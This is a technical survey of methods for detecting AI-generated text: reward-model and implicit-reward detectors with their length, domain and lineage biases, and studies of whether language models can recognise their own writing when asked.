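The two GRM models are ordinary reward models that do well on a standard test of predicting which answer people prefer. As detectors they perform close to chance, with AUROCs of 50.6% and 46.2% across the four source models. They should do better than this if aligned models generally write text that earns higher rewards than human text.

The results depend heavily on the kind of text. On stories, GRM-gemma2-2B reached 70.2% and GRM-Llama3.2-3B reached 66.1%. On Yelp reviews they fell to 37.3% and 26.7%, so GRM-Llama3.2-3B scored the human review higher in almost three out of four pairs. ReMoDetect's unmodified reward model shows a similar pattern, with 95.5% on stories but less than 60% on abstracts and news. Lee and colleagues checked their claim with three other reward models, but only on stories, where it holds best.

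DetectRL's alterations explain some of the failure, since a reward model should give a low score to machine text full of misspellings. But the GRM models reached only 57.9% and 54.8% even on unaltered machine text.

The tests may also have put these reward models at a disadvantage. OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, the documentation for ReMoDetect's starting model, tells users to supply a question along with the answer. The GRM models likewise take as input a formatted conversation in which an assistant replies to a user. Liu and colleagues do not say what question, if any, they supplied. If they supplied none, the models scored restaurant reviews and abstracts without a question, a task very different from the one they were trained on.

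Another result in the same paper strengthens this suspicion. Liu and colleagues tested three Skywork reward models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose AUROCs were between 60% and 71% on the main tasks. On a task that alters the human texts instead of the machine texts, their AUROCs fell to between 31% and 39%. Part of that task adds misspellings to the human texts, which should make it easier for a reward model to rank them lower. A drop that large suggests that something other than writing quality affected the scores.

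The GRM results rule out the broad claim that any good reward model will give higher scores to machine text, however it is run. The claim may still hold when the reward model sees each text together with the prompt that produced it, and rerunning the test with the original prompts would settle this. However, the broad claim is the one that would be useful to someone checking a text of unknown origin.

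IRM averages 91.1% with the Llama-3.2-3B pair, while GRM-Llama3.2-3B, a reward model from the same model family, averages only 38.1%. If both scores measured human preference, their averages would probably be much closer. Implicit rewards also tend to be worse than ordinary reward models at predicting people's choices on unfamiliar text, so IRM is the better detector despite being the weaker judge of quality. It most likely measures how much a text resembles an assistant's writing, whether or not people like that writing.

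Liu and colleagues' results on another benchmark, RAID, fit this explanation. RAID includes text by base models, which Lee and colleagues had not tested. The figures are AUROCs in percent.

| Source of the text | IRM | ReMoDetect | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, tuned for chat | 99.4 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| Mistral, base | 62.3 | 59.2 | 69.8 |
| MPT, tuned for chat | 92.4 | 89.6 | 80.1 |
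| MPT, base | 57.6 | 43.1 | 48.8 |

Both reward-based methods, IRM and ReMoDetect, detect text from the tuned models well and text from the base models badly. Log-likelihood also detects base-model text less well, so that text must be harder to detect in general, but the drop is smaller. IRM and ReMoDetect therefore seem to respond to something that alignment adds.

### Length, polished text and the choice of models

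IRM adds up a value for each token, so its score depends on the text's length. Most texts get a negative score because alignment concentrates a model's probability on fewer ways of writing and leaves less for everything else. Suppose machine text averages −0.1 per token and human text averages −0.3. A 400-token machine text then scores −40 and a 100-token human text scores −30, so the human text looks more machine-like.

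In Liu and colleagues' tests, the best threshold changed roughly linearly with text length. When they set the threshold on texts of 160 to 180 words and applied it to other lengths, IRM's F1 averaged 82.3%, while ReMoDetect, which doesn't add up token scores, reached 88.5%. To correct for length, they divided the score by the number of tokens on RAID and one other benchmark, but they did not rerun the DetectRL length test that way.

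Wu, Huang and colleagues propose a more elaborate correction because they are concerned that rare tokens make the log ratio noisy. A change in probability from 0.001 to 0.004 adds 1.39 to the score, while a change from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 0.59, even though models estimate tiny probabilities least reliably. Their detector, LAPD, multiplies each token's log ratio by how surprising the token is under the tuned model. It then sums the results, subtracts the total expected if the base model had picked each token, and divides by the standard deviation of that total.

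To deal with noise, the multiplication gives more weight to tokens that have low probability under the tuned model. The reasoning is that human writers often choose tokens that the tuned model gives low probability and that alignment made less likely, so these tokens distinguish human text from model text. The division keeps the total on a comparable scale. Wu, Huang and colleagues report a relative improvement of 45.8% over the strongest earlier detectors across four benchmarks.

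IRM is less accurate when a model has polished the human texts, which DetectRL still counts as human. Its AUROC was 85.4% with polished human texts, compared with 95.5% when the human texts had been machine-translated into another language and back. At the threshold Liu and colleagues used, about 22% of the texts IRM flagged were polished human ones, in a test with roughly equal numbers of human and machine texts. That share would be much higher in a collection of mostly human essays. The paper also reports an AUROC of 80.8% for all rewritten human texts together, which is lower than its figure for any of the three kinds of rewriting, so the true size of the problem is unclear.

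DetectRL's age is another reason for caution. Binoculars came second on DetectRL, but Tang and colleagues tested it on newer benchmarks with a different pair of models, and its AUROC was 68.4% on DetectRL-X, a 2026 benchmark, and 46.4% on GEN. Their comparison did not include IRM.

Wu, Huang and colleagues prove that a standardized version of the log ratio beats Fast-DetectGPT, but their proof assumes that a base model assigns about the same likelihood to human and machine text. Tang and colleagues found that this assumption failed in opposite directions for two OpenAI models. The base model Falcon-7B gave text by GPT-OSS-20B a lower likelihood than human text in about 97% of pairs, but did so in only about 22% of pairs for the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

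Liu and colleagues presented IRM at a machine-learning conference in 2025, and the newest source models they tested date from around the start of that year. On DivScore, a benchmark of specialist writing, IRM averaged 98.4% on text by DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and o3-mini. ReMoDetect averaged 98.5%, so IRM did not have the advantage it had on DetectRL. ReMoDetect also reached 95.9% on DeepSeek-R1, far above the 78% that Qing and colleagues measured on Chinese text by the same model. The lower score on Chinese text probably had more to do with the language or the kinds of writing than with DeepSeek-R1 itself.

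A user's largest uncertainty is which pair of models to choose. Liu and colleagues tried ten pairs on DetectRL, and the 91.8% is their best result. Llama-3.2-3B was nearly as good, but Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.3%. Google's Gemma-2B reached 83.7%, but its successor, Gemma-2-2B, reached only 77.1%, slightly less than Binoculars with the same models. The two Qwen2 pairs from Alibaba averaged about 83%, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 69.7%, and Qwen3-8B averaged 60.6%.

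In both the Gemma and Qwen series, the newer models did worse, possibly because developers now include more instructions and machine-written text in pretraining. A recent base model would then already write somewhat like an assistant, and subtracting its log-probability would remove part of the signal. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and the Qwen3 model is also much larger than the earlier ones, which could affect its result. IRM needs no training, but a user needs labelled texts to choose a pair of models and set a threshold.

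IRM's results for each source model also depend slightly on the choice of pair. With the Llama-3.2-1B pair, IRM did best on text by Llama 2 70B, at 99.4%, compared with 96% to 97% on the other three source models. With the Gemma-2-2B pair, it did best on PaLM 2, another Google model, at 88.7%, though Claude Instant and Llama 2 were within two or three points.

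## Whether a reward score reveals which model wrote a text

IRM detects text from some models slightly better than text from others, so its score must depend a little on which model wrote the text. But the score can identify the model only if it differs more between models than it varies among texts from the same model.

Suppose a reward model gives human texts an average score of 0, texts by model A an average of 2.0 and texts by model B an average of 2.2. Within each group, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best threshold for separating human texts from model A's is 1.0, which is two standard deviations from either average and classifies about 98% of texts correctly. The best threshold for separating model A's texts from model B's is 2.1, which is a fifth of a standard deviation from either average and classifies about 58% correctly, compared with 50%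 for random guessing.

A large sample would reveal the difference between A and B. The average score of 100 independent texts has a standard deviation of 0.05, so an investigator who knew that all 100 came from the same model could tell A from B about 98% of the time. That might help someone studying a whole website, if A and B wrote about similar subjects, but it wouldn't help a teacher with one essay.

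Training a reward model as a detector probably makes attribution harder. ReMoDetect trains the reward model to score all machine texts above human ones, but not to separate one model's texts from another's. Lee and colleagues found that this training clustered the scores of GPT-4 Turbo's essays at the high end. If other models' scores cluster in the same place, they lose whatever information the original reward model's scores carried about which model wrote a text.

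The closest measurement of how well a single number identifies the model behind a text comes from likelihood-based detectors. Ko and colleagues tested several methods of choosing among five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama), but did not test a reward score. Binoculars identified the right family for 45.6% of texts and Fast-DetectGPT for 44.4%, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy was only about 32% when both the kind of writing and the model versions were new. Classifiers given the text itself were right more than 99% of the time on familiar kinds of writing and model versions, so the single scores had lost much of the identifying information in the texts.

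### What raises a reward score

A reward score combines everything that a reward model responds to, including some features that have little to do with quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of five such features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery of the user (sycophancy) and vagueness. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote the answer to strengthen one feature, and then rewrote the result to weaken that feature. Each pair consisted of the two rewrites, so both texts had been through the same kind of editing. Four reward models scored 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

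The reward models scored the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time, about as often as people preferred it. They scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, but people preferred it only 33.7% of the time. They scored the version with more jargon higher 47.5% of the time, while people preferred it 20.9% of the time. They scored the vaguer version higher about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. However, they chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did.

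Some of these preferences probably come from small imbalances in the training data. In a sample of the human choices used to train all four reward models, people chose a structured answer over an unstructured one 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon over one without it 54.4% of the time. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

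Many chatbots write long, list-filled answers, so a score that rises with these features should help separate chatbots from people. It isn't enough by itself, because two of the four reward models were the GRM models that did little better than chance as detectors. The score is also only a total, so it loses the combination of habits that might identify which model wrote a text. For example, a vague answer full of lists from model A and a long answer full of jargon from model B could both score 2.1.

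Reward models also differ in how they score longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models pairs of answers to school mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect. The OpenAssistant model that ReMoDetect started from picked the correct answer 49.5% of the time when both answers were about the same length, and 83.7% of the time when the correct one was padded to nearly three times that length. With the same padding, a newer reward model's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, possibly because its developers, the Allen Institute for AI, had tried to remove the usual preference for length. A wordy model's text could therefore score relatively high on one reward model and low on another.

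### Whether reward models favour their own lineage

A reward model may favour text by the language model it was built from. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RewardBench 2* with 977 prompts, each answered by eight models. Each of their reward models was built from Llama, Qwen or Tülu. Raw scores from different reward models are not comparable, so they had each reward model rank the eight answers to every prompt and averaged the ranks.

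Malik and colleagues checked whether reward models built from Qwen ranked Qwen's answers higher than other reward models did. They made this comparison because a high rank alone could mean that Qwen had written better answers. Reward models built from Qwen, Llama and Tülu each ranked their own model's answers higher than other reward models did. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it appeared with both collections of human and machine preferences used to train the reward models. The training data also affected the rankings. Reward models trained on Tülu's preference data, which included answers by a Tülu model, ranked Tülu's answers even higher.

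Tülu and Llama's own chat model share a base model, so this lean must depend partly on later training. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude models used as judges had a similar lean towards their own families, but Llama and Mistral models did not.

Pretraining also affects a reward model's scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the reward models came from the same developer and used the same preference data, but one was built from Google's Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". They found matching differences in the probabilities that the underlying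 language models gave to such words before any reward training.

They then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama on identical data. The gap between the two narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant, although training on 100,000 or more comparisons made it much smaller. These experiments tested the effect of which model a reward model was trained from, not which model wrote the text it scores. But they suggest a reason for the lean that Malik and colleagues found. A reward model may keep some of its parent's word probabilities, and the parent's text contains many of the words that the parent rates as likely.

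Fein and colleagues tried to measure this kind of familiarity directly. For a language model m, a prompt x and an answer y, they start with the log-likelihood per byte (a byte is about one letter of English):

s_m(y | x) = log p_m(y | x) / bytes(y)

Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the figure comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. They then subtract the median of the same figure over a panel of other language models:

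Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s_p(y | x) over the other models p

If a 1,000-byte answer has a log-likelihood of −600 under Qwen, its log-likelihood per byte is −0.60. If the median for the other models is −0.65, the difference is +0.05, so Qwen assigns the answer a higher probability than a typical model does. A cliché to which every model assigns a high probability would have a difference near zero.

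The last step is to compute the correlation between this difference and the reward over many answers. Fein and colleagues call a nonzero correlation model-style sensitivity. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings of the same items and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. They took 4,800 answers written by 24 models and computed the likelihoods with ten language models. The table gives some of the correlations for each reward model, including the one computed with the language model it was built from.

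| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Its own parent | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute, from Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.12 |
| Skywork, from Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 | 0.05 |
| Skywork, from Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Skywork, from Qwen3-0.6B | 0.37 | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| OpenAssistant | 0.18 | not in the panel | 0.16 | −0.23 |

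The absolute values of the correlations averaged only 0.08 to 0.12 across the ten language models. The square of a correlation roughly measures how much of the variation in one ranking is shared with the other. That share is about 1% on average and 14% for the largest correlation in the table.

The reward models don't seem to favor the language models they were built from much. All five, including the two built from Llama, had their highest positive correlation with Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison that Malik and colleagues used, applied to these reward models, also gives little sign of such a preference. For text to which Llama 3.1 8B assigns unusually high probability, the correlations are 0.11 and 0.19 for the two reward models built from it, and 0.17 and 0.10 for the two built from Qwen3.

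Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up the styles of whichever models wrote their training examples, which could explain why they share a favourite. Subject matter might also contribute, because the analysis pools answers to different prompts. If Qwen2.5-7B is especially good at predicting computer code, and code earns high rewards, then rewards would correlate with likelihood under Qwen2.5-7B even without any preference for its style. The measure is also based on how likely a text is under a model, not on whether that model wrote it.

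### Whether disagreement between reward models could identify a source

If reward models have different biases, the difference between their scores for a text might reveal something about its source. In the table, text to which Llama 2 assigns unusually high probability tends to rank high with the OpenAssistant reward model and low with Skywork's Llama model, and the pattern is reversed for Gemma 2. The gap between the two scores should therefore give some information about whether a text resembles Llama 2's writing or Gemma 2's. This is an inference, since no published study appears to have tested it as an attribution method.

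In the invented example, suppose a second reward model scores A's texts higher instead, with an average of 2.2 for A and 2.0 for B, and again a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the second score from the first gives an average of −0.2 for A and +0.2 for B. If the two scores otherwise vary independently, a threshold at zero is right about 61% of the time, barely better than the 58% from one score. But if the scores have a correlation of 0.9 within each model's texts, subtraction removes most of the variation they share, and the same threshold is right about 81% of the time.

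Real reward models may not agree that closely. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes ten reward models trained under identical conditions. Their scores for the same answer typically had a variance of 3.8 on ordinary chat and 5.1 on safety questions, or a standard deviation of about two points. Some of this variation doesn't matter, because only differences between scores count, but the ten models also disagreed about which of two answers was better. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also found meaningful disagreement among ten reward models built from the same Gemma model. A difference between two reward models is therefore weak evidence about lineage unless it is larger than the differences between reward models with the same parent.

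Ko and colleagues' comparison gives some indirect support for using several measurements. Sniffer, an older method that contrasts statistics computed with several language models, identified the right family for 76% of texts, compared with 45.6% for Binoculars. Sniffer's accuracy fell to 47.6% when the kind of writing and the model versions were both new. A set of reward scores might show a similar gain and a similar weakness. But reward scores could also overlap more than Sniffer's statistics do, because developers train reward models towards much the same human preferences.

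OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the language models behind GPT and Claude, which people most often want to identify, so outsiders cannot build a reward model from either and test whether it scores that model's texts higher. They could still collect texts by GPT and Claude, score them with a dozen public reward models and train a classifier on each text's scores. Ko and colleagues' benchmark would suit this test because it gives all five model families the same prompts, which keeps differences in subject matter from being mistaken for differences between models.

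## Asking a model whether it wrote a text

A simpler approach is to show a model a text and ask whether the model wrote it. Anyone who can chat with GPT or Claude can do this, without training data or token probabilities. In published tests, accuracy has ranged from well below chance to about 95%, and much of that variation comes from how researchers asked the question.

### How each format can mislead

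In paired presentation, the model is given two answers to the same request, one its own and one by another model or a person, and is asked to pick the one it wrote. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model that always picks the first text would score 100% if its own text always came first. Researchers therefore show each pair in both orders, which brings that model's score down to 50%.

The order in which a model sees two texts can have a very large effect on which one it chooses. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the texts, GPT-4 switched to the other text in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%, which means Llama 2 was mostly choosing by position. These rates cover questions about quality as well as authorship.

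A researcher can't measure this position bias once and subtract it, because it changes with the number and length of the answers. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) found that Gemini 1.0 Pro favoured neither position when given two answers but strongly favoured the last when given three or five. Claude 3 Opus favoured the last answer and Llama 3 8B the first, and all three models' biases grew as the answers got longer.

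In individual presentation, the evaluator gives a model one text and asks whether the model wrote it, yes or no. This is closer to the situation of a teacher, who has one essay and usually nothing to compare it with. But some models answer no to almost every text and others almost always answer yes, so their accuracy depends on what share of the test texts they wrote.

Suppose a model wrote 100 of 1,000 test texts. If it always answers no, it is right 90% of the time. A second model, which also wrote 100 of the texts, accepts 60% of its own and rejects 80% of the others. It is right about 60 + 720 texts, or 78%. The second model has some ability to recognise its own writing and the first has shown none, yet the first has the higher accuracy. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, avoid this problem by giving both kinds of text equal weight:

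corrected accuracy = ½ × (share of own texts accepted + share of other texts rejected)

The model that always answers no now scores 50%, and the second model scores 70%. But a teacher still could not rely on the second model, because it answers yes for 240 texts and wrote only 60 of them.

The last format is a choice from a list, either of several texts or of several model names. Guessing does worse as the list grows, so raw accuracies from lists of different lengths are not comparable. Davidson and colleagues convert between them with a simple model. They assume that each answer by another model gets a score from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that the model's own answer gets a score from the same curve shifted by X, and that the model picks the highest score. With two answers, this gives:

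P(picks its own) = Φ(X / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If X is 0.5, the model picks its own answer 64% of the time from two answers and about a third of the time from five, where guessing would give 20%. An accuracy of 33% with five answers can therefore reflect the same ability as 64% with two.

Asking a model to choose from a list of names has a further weakness, because the model may pick one name too often. If ten models each wrote a tenth of the texts and one of them always picks its own name, it identifies all of its own texts correctly but scores only 10% overall.

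### Picking its own text out of two

The 73.5% accuracy for GPT-4 that Lee and colleagues compared with their reward model was measured on summaries of news articles. Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 articles from each of two collections that came with human summaries, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise them. They matched the punctuation and capitalisation of the models' summaries to the human ones, so that formatting would not reveal the source. They then gave each model an article with two summaries and asked which one it had written.

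All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the other two models at all, and GPT-3.5 struggled to tell its own from GPT-4's. The test therefore partly measured the ability to tell human text from machine text. A model that can identify the human summary can pick the other one and be right without recognising its own writing.

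Davidson and colleagues left people out of the comparison. They borrowed the idea of security questions, such as a bank's question about a customer's first teacher, and asked ten models to write questions whose answers would reveal which model had answered. Many questions invited arbitrary choices, for example by asking the model to invent a being with three powers. Others asked for a poem or a count of the letter "e" in a sentence.

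All ten models then answered a sample of the questions without being told what the questions were for. The researchers discarded answers that named a model or company. Finally, each model had to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five answers to the same question. Each model made more than 45,000 such choices.

The table shows accuracy in percent for answers limited to 100 words, where guessing gives 50%. A preamble is an opening such as a compliment to the user, and a refusal is a remark such as "an AI system cannot have childhood memories". Standard errors are two or three points for plain answers and up to nine for the others.

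| Model | Plain answers | With a preamble | With a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 67 | 80 | 88 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 62 | 82 | 75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55 | 65 | 67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 52 | 57 | 54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 52 | 62 | 49 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51 | 60 | 62 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 45 | 49 | 49 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43 | 41 | 44 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41 | 37 | 42 |
| Command R+ | 37 | 36 | 39 |

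A model that could not tell the answers apart would score about 50%, so Command R+, at 37%, must have detected a difference and regularly picked the wrong answer. In tests without a length limit, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 both usually picked Opus's answer over GPT-3.5's. Opus chose its own answer about 88% of the time, and GPT-3.5 chose its own only about 30%.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that models pick the answer they consider best, whoever wrote it. When they asked the models which answer they preferred, without mentioning authorship, the pattern of choices was much the same. The order of the models also resembles public rankings of ability. GPT-4 is a clear exception, since it was among the strongest models of the time but did little better than guessing on plain answers. So quality explains much of the pattern but probably not all of it.

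Some questions worked for some models, with accuracies above 90%, usually because the model's answer had a typical opening, refusal or layout. But no single question exceeded 70% accuracy for more than five of the ten models, and models did no better on questions they had written themselves. A series of well-chosen questions might still identify the model behind an anonymous chatbot. It wouldn't help with an existing essay, because you would need to know which model wrote the essay before you could question it.

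Later models are much better at picking their own text from a pair. St. Amand and colleagues tested 21 models on summaries of how-to articles, general conversation, safety questions and programming. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 reached about 80% or more on all four, and Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 95% on the summaries. But Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored significantly below 50% on several of them.

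These results reflect the same habit of choosing the better answer. St. Amand and colleagues compared accuracy with each model's rating on Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. A model's paired accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher for every 100 points by which its rating exceeded its opponent's. The gap in ratings accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in accuracy.

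Their statistical fit also estimates how well each model would recognize its own text against an opponent with the same rating. The average is 60%, and 17 of the 23 tested configurations are clearly above 50%, so some recognition seems to remain when quality is roughly equal. The estimate is rough because two models with the same overall rating can still differ in quality on a particular task, and they did not control for other differences such as length.

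### Judging a single text

Models lose most of this ability when they have no second text to compare. In Panickssery and colleagues' single-text tests, only GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries with much accuracy, though it almost always denied having written a summary, even its own. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 usually claimed to have written the summary, whether or not they had.

GPT-4 could answer no and still score above chance because the researchers scored its confidence instead of its answers. They took the probability it gave to "yes" for its own summary and divided it by the sum of the "yes" probabilities for both summaries. Suppose GPT-4 gives "yes" a probability of 4% for its own summary and 1% for Llama 2's. A user would see it answer no both times, but its score is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, so it has told the summaries apart.

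In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) scored the models' answers directly. They tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, on subjects such as remote work, renewable energy and life in a smart city. Every model then judged all 1,000 texts at each length, answering the question "Did you generate this text?"

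A model that always answered no would have scored 90%. The ten models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, and none scored above 90% at either length. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never answered yes. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered yes for nearly half of the texts.

The drop in accuracy on longer texts is surprising, since a longer text should contain more clues. Much of it came from one model. The lowest accuracy on long texts was 11.4%. Only a model that answered yes to nearly everything could score that low, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only one that mostly answered yes. The other nine averaged about 79%.

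A model with accuracy below 90% may still be able to recognise its own text, as the earlier example of 78% showed. Bai and colleagues therefore also report F1 scores, all of which were below 30%. Answering yes to every text would give an F1 of 18%. The models with relatively high F1 scores, including GLM-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also claimed many texts by others. A few models could have a weak ability to recognise their own text, but the answers would be of no practical use.

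St. Amand and colleagues told each model that half the texts were its own, then corrected for any bias toward answering yes or no. Most models' accuracy was still close to 50%. The table shows the estimated accuracies, in percent, against an opponent with the same Arena rating.

| Model | Two texts | One text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72 | 62 |
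| GPT-4.1 | 53 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44 | 46 |
| Average of all configurations | 60 | 54 |

Two of the models that are best at recognizing their own text in a pair perform close to chance on single texts. They seem to rely mostly on comparison, perhaps because a second text shows which features are unusual. GPT-4.1, unusually, did better without a second text, and St. Amand and colleagues found no clear explanation.

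Even Claude Opus 4.1's 62% accuracy would be a poor basis for attribution. If an investigator asked ten models with that error rate whether they wrote a text, three or four of the nine that didn't would typically answer yes.

### Naming the source from ten candidates

Bai and colleagues also gave the models a list of all ten names and asked which one had written each text. They were right 10.3% of the time at one length and 10.9% at the other, against 10% for guessing. (The paper's introduction and its results section disagree about which figure belongs to which length.)

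The guesses strongly favored GPT and Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts but received 94.0% of the guesses on short texts and 97.7% on long ones. Only five of the ten models ever named themselves as the author of a short text, and only four did so for a long one. A guess of "GPT" or "Claude" from one of these models was therefore almost no evidence of which model had written the text.

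Not knowing their own names explains little of this. When Bai and colleagues asked the models who they were, nine gave the right family every time. GLM-4.5 was right only half the time and otherwise said it was Claude. Another problem appears in the written reasoning of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and GLM, which often treated GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as the best models and attributed good writing to them.

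Some of the reasoning did cite specific clues, but these could be misleading. GPT-5 attributed one text by Gemini to Claude because it contained the phrase "not merely". In the long texts, Gemini used that phrase more than any other model, and Claude used it much less. GPT-5 also sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up name, because its training data ended before the model had a public name.

That last mistake suggests that the test was partly unfair, because a model can hardly recognise the style of a version that its training data doesn't mention. But asking for the model family instead of the exact version didn't help in a small preliminary test. Telling the models, before the yes-or-no question, that one of the ten had written the text didn't help either. Newer models are far better at this, at least at identifying the lab, judging by Desai and colleagues' figure of 98% for Claude Opus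 5.5.

### Why the studies disagree

The comparison text matters a great deal. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a self-recognition task in a larger set of tests for 18 models. A model continues a 128-character opening, and the researchers pair its continuation with the original human one, labelling the writers Entity 1 and Entity 2. In one version, the model identifies which entity it is. In the other, it receives a new pair of texts and matches each to an entity. Random guessing would be 50% accurate in both versions.

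A model can pass the first version by noticing which text sounds like a machine and the second by matching styles, so neither requires it to tell itself from other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to score above 50% on this task and every other ability in the benchmark. Three people who tried the task in a pilot study got everything right. A model could score high here and still fail completely on Bai and colleagues' test, where every text came from a machine. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that results on the original version of the task were also mixed, with some models clearly above chance.

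When the comparison text comes from another model, the strength of that model matters. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models that Panickssery and colleagues tested, so a habit of choosing the better summary would have raised its score. Davidson and colleagues tested ten models, and the same habit lowered the scores of the weaker ones. But GPT-4 was no better at telling its own summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's, which counts against this explanation of its score. If it had only been judging quality, it should have done better against Llama 2, the weaker model.

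The kind of writing also changes the result. Panickssery and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with pairs of ten-sentence fables, in which GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4, which scored below 50%. Davidson and colleagues suggest that short, structured news summaries may be a special case.

The wording of the question may also affect the answer. In a paired test, the model is told that it wrote one of the texts and has to choose. A model asked "Did you generate this text?" has no memory of the earlier conversation, so "no" is a reasonable answer. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". Bai and colleagues also suggest that developers may have trained commercial models not to recognise themselves. In either case, a "no" could reflect caution more than an inability to tell the model's own text from others.

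Measurements that don't rely on the model's answer support this to some extent. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that each of five aligned models predicted the next token more confidently on its own text than on any other model's. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) trained classifiers on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, and found the signal in nearly all of its layers. But these methods need access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use them on GPT or Claude.

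Where the text appears in the conversation also affects accuracy. St. Amand and colleagues sometimes placed the texts where the model's own earlier replies would normally appear, and told it that another model might have written them. With this change, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated accuracy against an equally rated opponent rose from 54% to 69% when it judged pairs of texts, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 62% to 54% when it judged single texts. A self-recognition accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows exactly how the model was tested.

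### Training a model to recognise a text

Asking works much better after a little training. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training the finished models further on pairs of summaries of 500 articles with the right choice marked. Both models then picked their own summaries with more than 90% accuracy. Fine-tuning on one collection of news articles also helped on the other. So the summaries already contained enough information to identify their source, but the models failed to use it before fine-tuning.

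It is less clear that the models had learned anything about themselves. St. Amand and colleagues trained Qwen 3.0 30B to claim text by a different model, GPT-OSS 120B, as its own, using only pairs of answers from general conversation. Qwen's accuracy at picking out GPT-OSS's text rose by 75 percentage points on summaries and 95 on safety questions, but fell by 5 on programming. The gain on safety questions may overstate Qwen's ability, since GPT-OSS refuses most of them and a refusal is easy to spot.

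The word "own" is thus little more than a label that training can attach to any model's style. An investigator could use this to train an open model, without Anthropic's help, to recognise text by Claude. But the training would require texts known to be Claude's, and the investigator could use those to train an ordinary classifier instead.

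## What a model relies on when it recognises its own writing

Training can make a model identify another model's text as its own, so a correct "yes, I wrote this" doesn't show self-knowledge. A model without such training might base its answer on a text's length, quality or predictability, its general resemblance to chatbot writing, or its position in a conversation. Many models write alike in some of these respects, so a model that relies on those will also identify their texts as its own.

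### Aligned writing or the model's own

The most detailed study of a single model is Ackerman and Panickssery's *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct* (2024). They had Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, summarise news articles and Wikipedia passages and continue the openings of human-written documents. Then they asked it to pick its own text out of a pair. The prompt included the article or opening and the instructions the writer had followed, which a teacher checking an essay would usually not have.

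At first, the model was surprisingly good at telling its own text from text by people and other models. But its news summaries were typically 1.5 times as long as the human ones, and it based its answers partly on length. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore cut all the texts to the same length. The model could then still tell its text from human text, though usually less accurately. It lost most or all of its ability to tell its text from that of other aligned models. On the Wikipedia passages, its accuracy against human text improved after the cut, because the human passages had been longer and length had misled it.

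The base version of the same model failed these tests. It did even worse on uncut news summaries than on cut ones, partly because it detected the difference in length but attributed the longer summaries, which were its own, to someone else.

Ackerman and Panickssery also showed the models one text at a time. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human one. Guessing would give 50%. The perplexity column gives the percentage of pairs in which the aligned model assigned a lower perplexity to its own text than to the human text.

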